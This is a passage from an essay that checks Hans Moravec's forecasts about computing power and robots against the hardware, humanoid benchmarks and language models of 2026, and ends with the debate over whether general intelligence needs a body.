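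It is not publicly known whether Anthropic uses evolutionary search. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. The clearest public case of evolutionary search speeding up the development of a leading model is still AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time.

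## Moravec's timetable compared with the machines of 2026

The models that now help build their successors learned mainly from human text, not from a robot's experience of the world. Moravec expected robotics to lead. He put dates on his forecasts, and enough time has passed to check most of them.

### 100 million MIPS for $1,000

In 1998 Moravec predicted that before 2030 home computers would reach 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second), his estimate of the human brain's computing power. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once a computer that powerful cost about $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. It went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

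This is an impressive result for a forecast made 27 years earlier, but an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same. Each is roughly one small calculation, and Moravec described an instruction as work like adding two 10-digit numbers. But a computer also uses instructions to fetch data, compare values and determine which step comes next, and a FLOP count leaves these out. The card's figure is for numbers with only about seven digits, and the card comes near it only when it does the same operation on thousands of numbers at once.

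Neural networks consist mostly of such operations, so the forecast holds for them, but it fails for programs that keep branching. A 16-core desktop processor that runs at five billion cycles a second and completes three instructions per cycle on each core reaches 240,000 MIPS, about 400 times less than the forecast requires. Moravec made the same distinction for Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for general work.

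Moravec was too optimistic about memory. He estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, and noted that computers had always had about one megabyte for each MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 of his estimate for the brain.

Nobody has made a home computer think like a person just by installing such a card. This supports McCarthy's objection that speed alone would not be enough. It doesn't contradict Moravec, who expected human-like robots in the 2030s at the earliest.

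### Robots that find their way but can't do the chores

Moravec predicted a lizard-like robot, able to do almost any simple chore, by 2010, and later moved the date to 2020. He expected robot vacuum cleaners to come first, and in 2000 he imagined a low machine that would learn its way around a house, clean the empty rooms and return to a dock to recharge. Shops now sell many machines like it. The first Roomba, from 2002, was much simpler, and Moravec (2003), in *robotics*, credited it with a fraction of a beetle's intelligence. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, put the market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion.

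Moravec thought makers would then add arms for dusting and picking things up, and that general household robots would follow within a few years, but they did not. Rivière and Denain found that robots were delivering food in several cities and carrying goods around warehouses, but that most tasks involving handling objects were still confined to the laboratory. The main exceptions were simple jobs in controlled places, such as picking items from warehouse shelves.

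Driverless cars also came later than early demonstrations suggested. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle drove itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the public only in 2020, 25 years later, even though computers had become vastly faster in that time.

Moravec expected the mouse-like robot to learn from its own successes and failures at work, by 2020 in the 1991 timetable and by about 2033 in the later one. Robots of 2026 do most of their learning before they start work. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) describes one in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that took about 40 seconds to move each box. Its maker had to retrain it for every new product. Moravec did foresee factory training, in which large computers would learn from many examples and copy the results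 into thousands of robots.

Moravec expected robots by 2030 to have a monkey-like ability to rehearse tasks in a simulated world. Simulated rehearsal now exists, but developers run it while building the robot's software, whereas Moravec's robot would have simulated its owner's kitchen for itself before cooking there. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon turns a filmed scene into thousands of simulated trials for training robots. *SIMPLE* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) offers researchers 60 simulated tasks in 50 indoor scenes, with more than 1,000 objects.

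Moravec estimated that robots were advancing ten million times as fast as evolution. In 2003 he compared the best robots to guppies and put 350 million years of evolution between that level and the human one. At his rate, the 23 years to 2026 cover 230 million of those years, which would put robots at the level animals had reached about 120 million years ago, long after the first small mammals appeared. Robots should therefore now be about as capable as mice. Some can follow a written instruction to sort car parts, which no mouse could do, but none could look after itself for a year in an unfamiliar house, as a mouse can. Robots have gained abilities in such a different order from animals that the animal scale no longer measures their progress well.

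### What humanoids could do in late 2026

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the model controlled Apollo 2 humanoids on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants. The robots took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, with a 96% success rate.

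Google DeepMind called this a pilot. If the 96% applies to each part, a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift makes 20 mistakes, whereas Moravec's customers would forgive one mistake in six months. Rivière and Denain report over 99% for robots already working in warehouses. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* quotes Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, as saying that the last 4% would be difficult. The model also runs on remote servers, which delays its responses. Its developers have to choose between accuracy in a few situations and competence in many.

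The company reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's in laboratory tests. These are relative gains, and some of the earlier rates were low. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb with a five-fingered hand, but 36% for screwing one in and 32% for using a dustpan. A gain of 30% to 100% would raise the dustpan rate to between 42% and 64%.

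Later that month the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general language models could control a simulated humanoid, as Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Nine models wrote code to direct the robot's movements, while a separate controller kept it balanced. They had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, followed by trials in rooms they hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 trials. All nine models steered through a warehouse without moving any packages, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they racked five dishes in total. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it had squeezed the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it with the fingers.

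Longer jobs are even harder. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports on LADDER, which tests sequences of actions. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* covers Robots' Last Exam, which tests whole jobs in simulated cafés, shops and offices.

| Test | Best result |
|---|---|
| Sorting parts in a car factory | 96% |
| Ten household and industrial tasks, simulated | 61 of 100 |
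| Single steps of a job, simulated | 46 of 80 |
| Eight to ten actions in a row | about a third |
| Whole jobs with a simulated robot body | 0 of 16 |

The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but small error rates on each action explain part of the pattern. If nine actions each succeed 96% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole sequence succeeds 69% of the time. A robot that completes a third of such sequences succeeds at each action about 88% of the time.

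Moving the body has turned out to be easier for robots than using the hands. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has. The best time a year earlier was over 20 seconds. Understanding AI explains that using the hands is harder because a floor stays put, whereas a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when picked up. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 manipulation tasks that he thought would challenge the field, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. The company Physical Intelligence did ten of them within four months, but its robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts and usually took four to ten times as long as a person.

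### Reasoning came first

Robotics has not led the way as Moravec expected it to. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* observed that almost all the visible progress in AI was in work that can be done inside a computer. The agent that broke the circle-packing record in August 2026 had written its own solver. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* recounts that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and showed it formatting legal documents, navigating a government website and making a 3D model of a car transmission. The laundry failures came in November, with a later version of the same model.

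In his 1998 paper, Moravec compared advancing computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the high peaks. He was right that computers would match people at mathematics before they matched them at manual skills. Social interaction fits his ordering less well, since chatbots could hold a written conversation long before robots could load a dishwasher.

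Engineers have also begun to join reasoning programs to robots, as Moravec expected. In 1991 he forecast that such programs would be "quite superhuman" within 40 years. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can navigate and handle objects when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. Combining the two is attractive because they have different strengths. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, Astra excelled at tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, the best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths.

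Computing power also mattered as much as Moravec said. He blamed AI's slow early progress on the computers its researchers used, which stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 while general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold. Once researchers had faster machines, programs began to read text and recognise speech. Language models have since improved with more computing power.

The supply of examples explains better than computing power why machines learned to use language before they learned to handle objects, since robot developers can buy the same chips as language-model developers. People had already written an enormous amount about mathematics, law and programming, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard to squeeze a bag of crisps. Robot developers have to collect such data themselves. Physical Intelligence's robot learned to turn a sock inside out from 176 demonstrations by people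 operating it remotely, about eight hours of data. Google DeepMind used 5,000 hours of recorded handling to give its robots a sense of touch, which is about two and a half years of one person's full-time work.

Moravec missed this shortcut. In his 2003 encyclopedia article, he wrote that neural networks needed huge numbers of examples to learn simple relationships, and he thought them useful only in limited areas. He also thought reasoning programs would lack common sense until robots connected their symbols to the world. In 1991 he complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. The language models of 2026 can explain what a bicycle is after training on text and pictures.

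Engineers therefore did not need to build a lizard, a mouse and a monkey to get strong general reasoning. This is the most serious failure of Moravec's proposal. His defenders can rightly reply that the models inherited the results of the animal sequence, because the people who wrote the text had bodies and evolved brains. That inheritance explains why the shortcut works, but it also means that nobody has to repeat the sequence.

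### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Some researchers still think that a machine without a body will lack something essential. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a program that only manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word leads only to more words, so for any of them to have meaning, some must connect to things the learner can perceive. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that current models, though strong at advanced mathematics and coding, lack an embodied understanding of the physical world. It cites their failures to keep track of tasks and recover from errors when they control robots.

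Around the same time as Harnad, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued, much as Moravec did, that perception and movement, which took a long time to evolve, were the hard part. He thought language and reason would be fairly simple once machines could perceive and move. He remains doubtful about using language models as robot brains. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him as saying that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics.

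Yann LeCun bases his argument on his 2024 estimate that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 50 times as much data as a large language model reads in training. But people who are blind from birth reason as well as anyone else, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most.

If these arguments mean that strong reasoning requires a body, what machines can do in mathematics and programming in 2026 refutes them. They hold up better as claims about physical skill, as the examples of the washing machine and the dishwasher show. Even there, Brooks is too dismissive of language. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest manipulation tasks starts from a broadly pretrained model, and several of these models build on systems already trained on images and text.

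It is also hard to predict which bodily senses a robot will need. Holson had assumed that putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he said that Physical Intelligence's robot did both using only cameras because its developers had given it more demonstrations.
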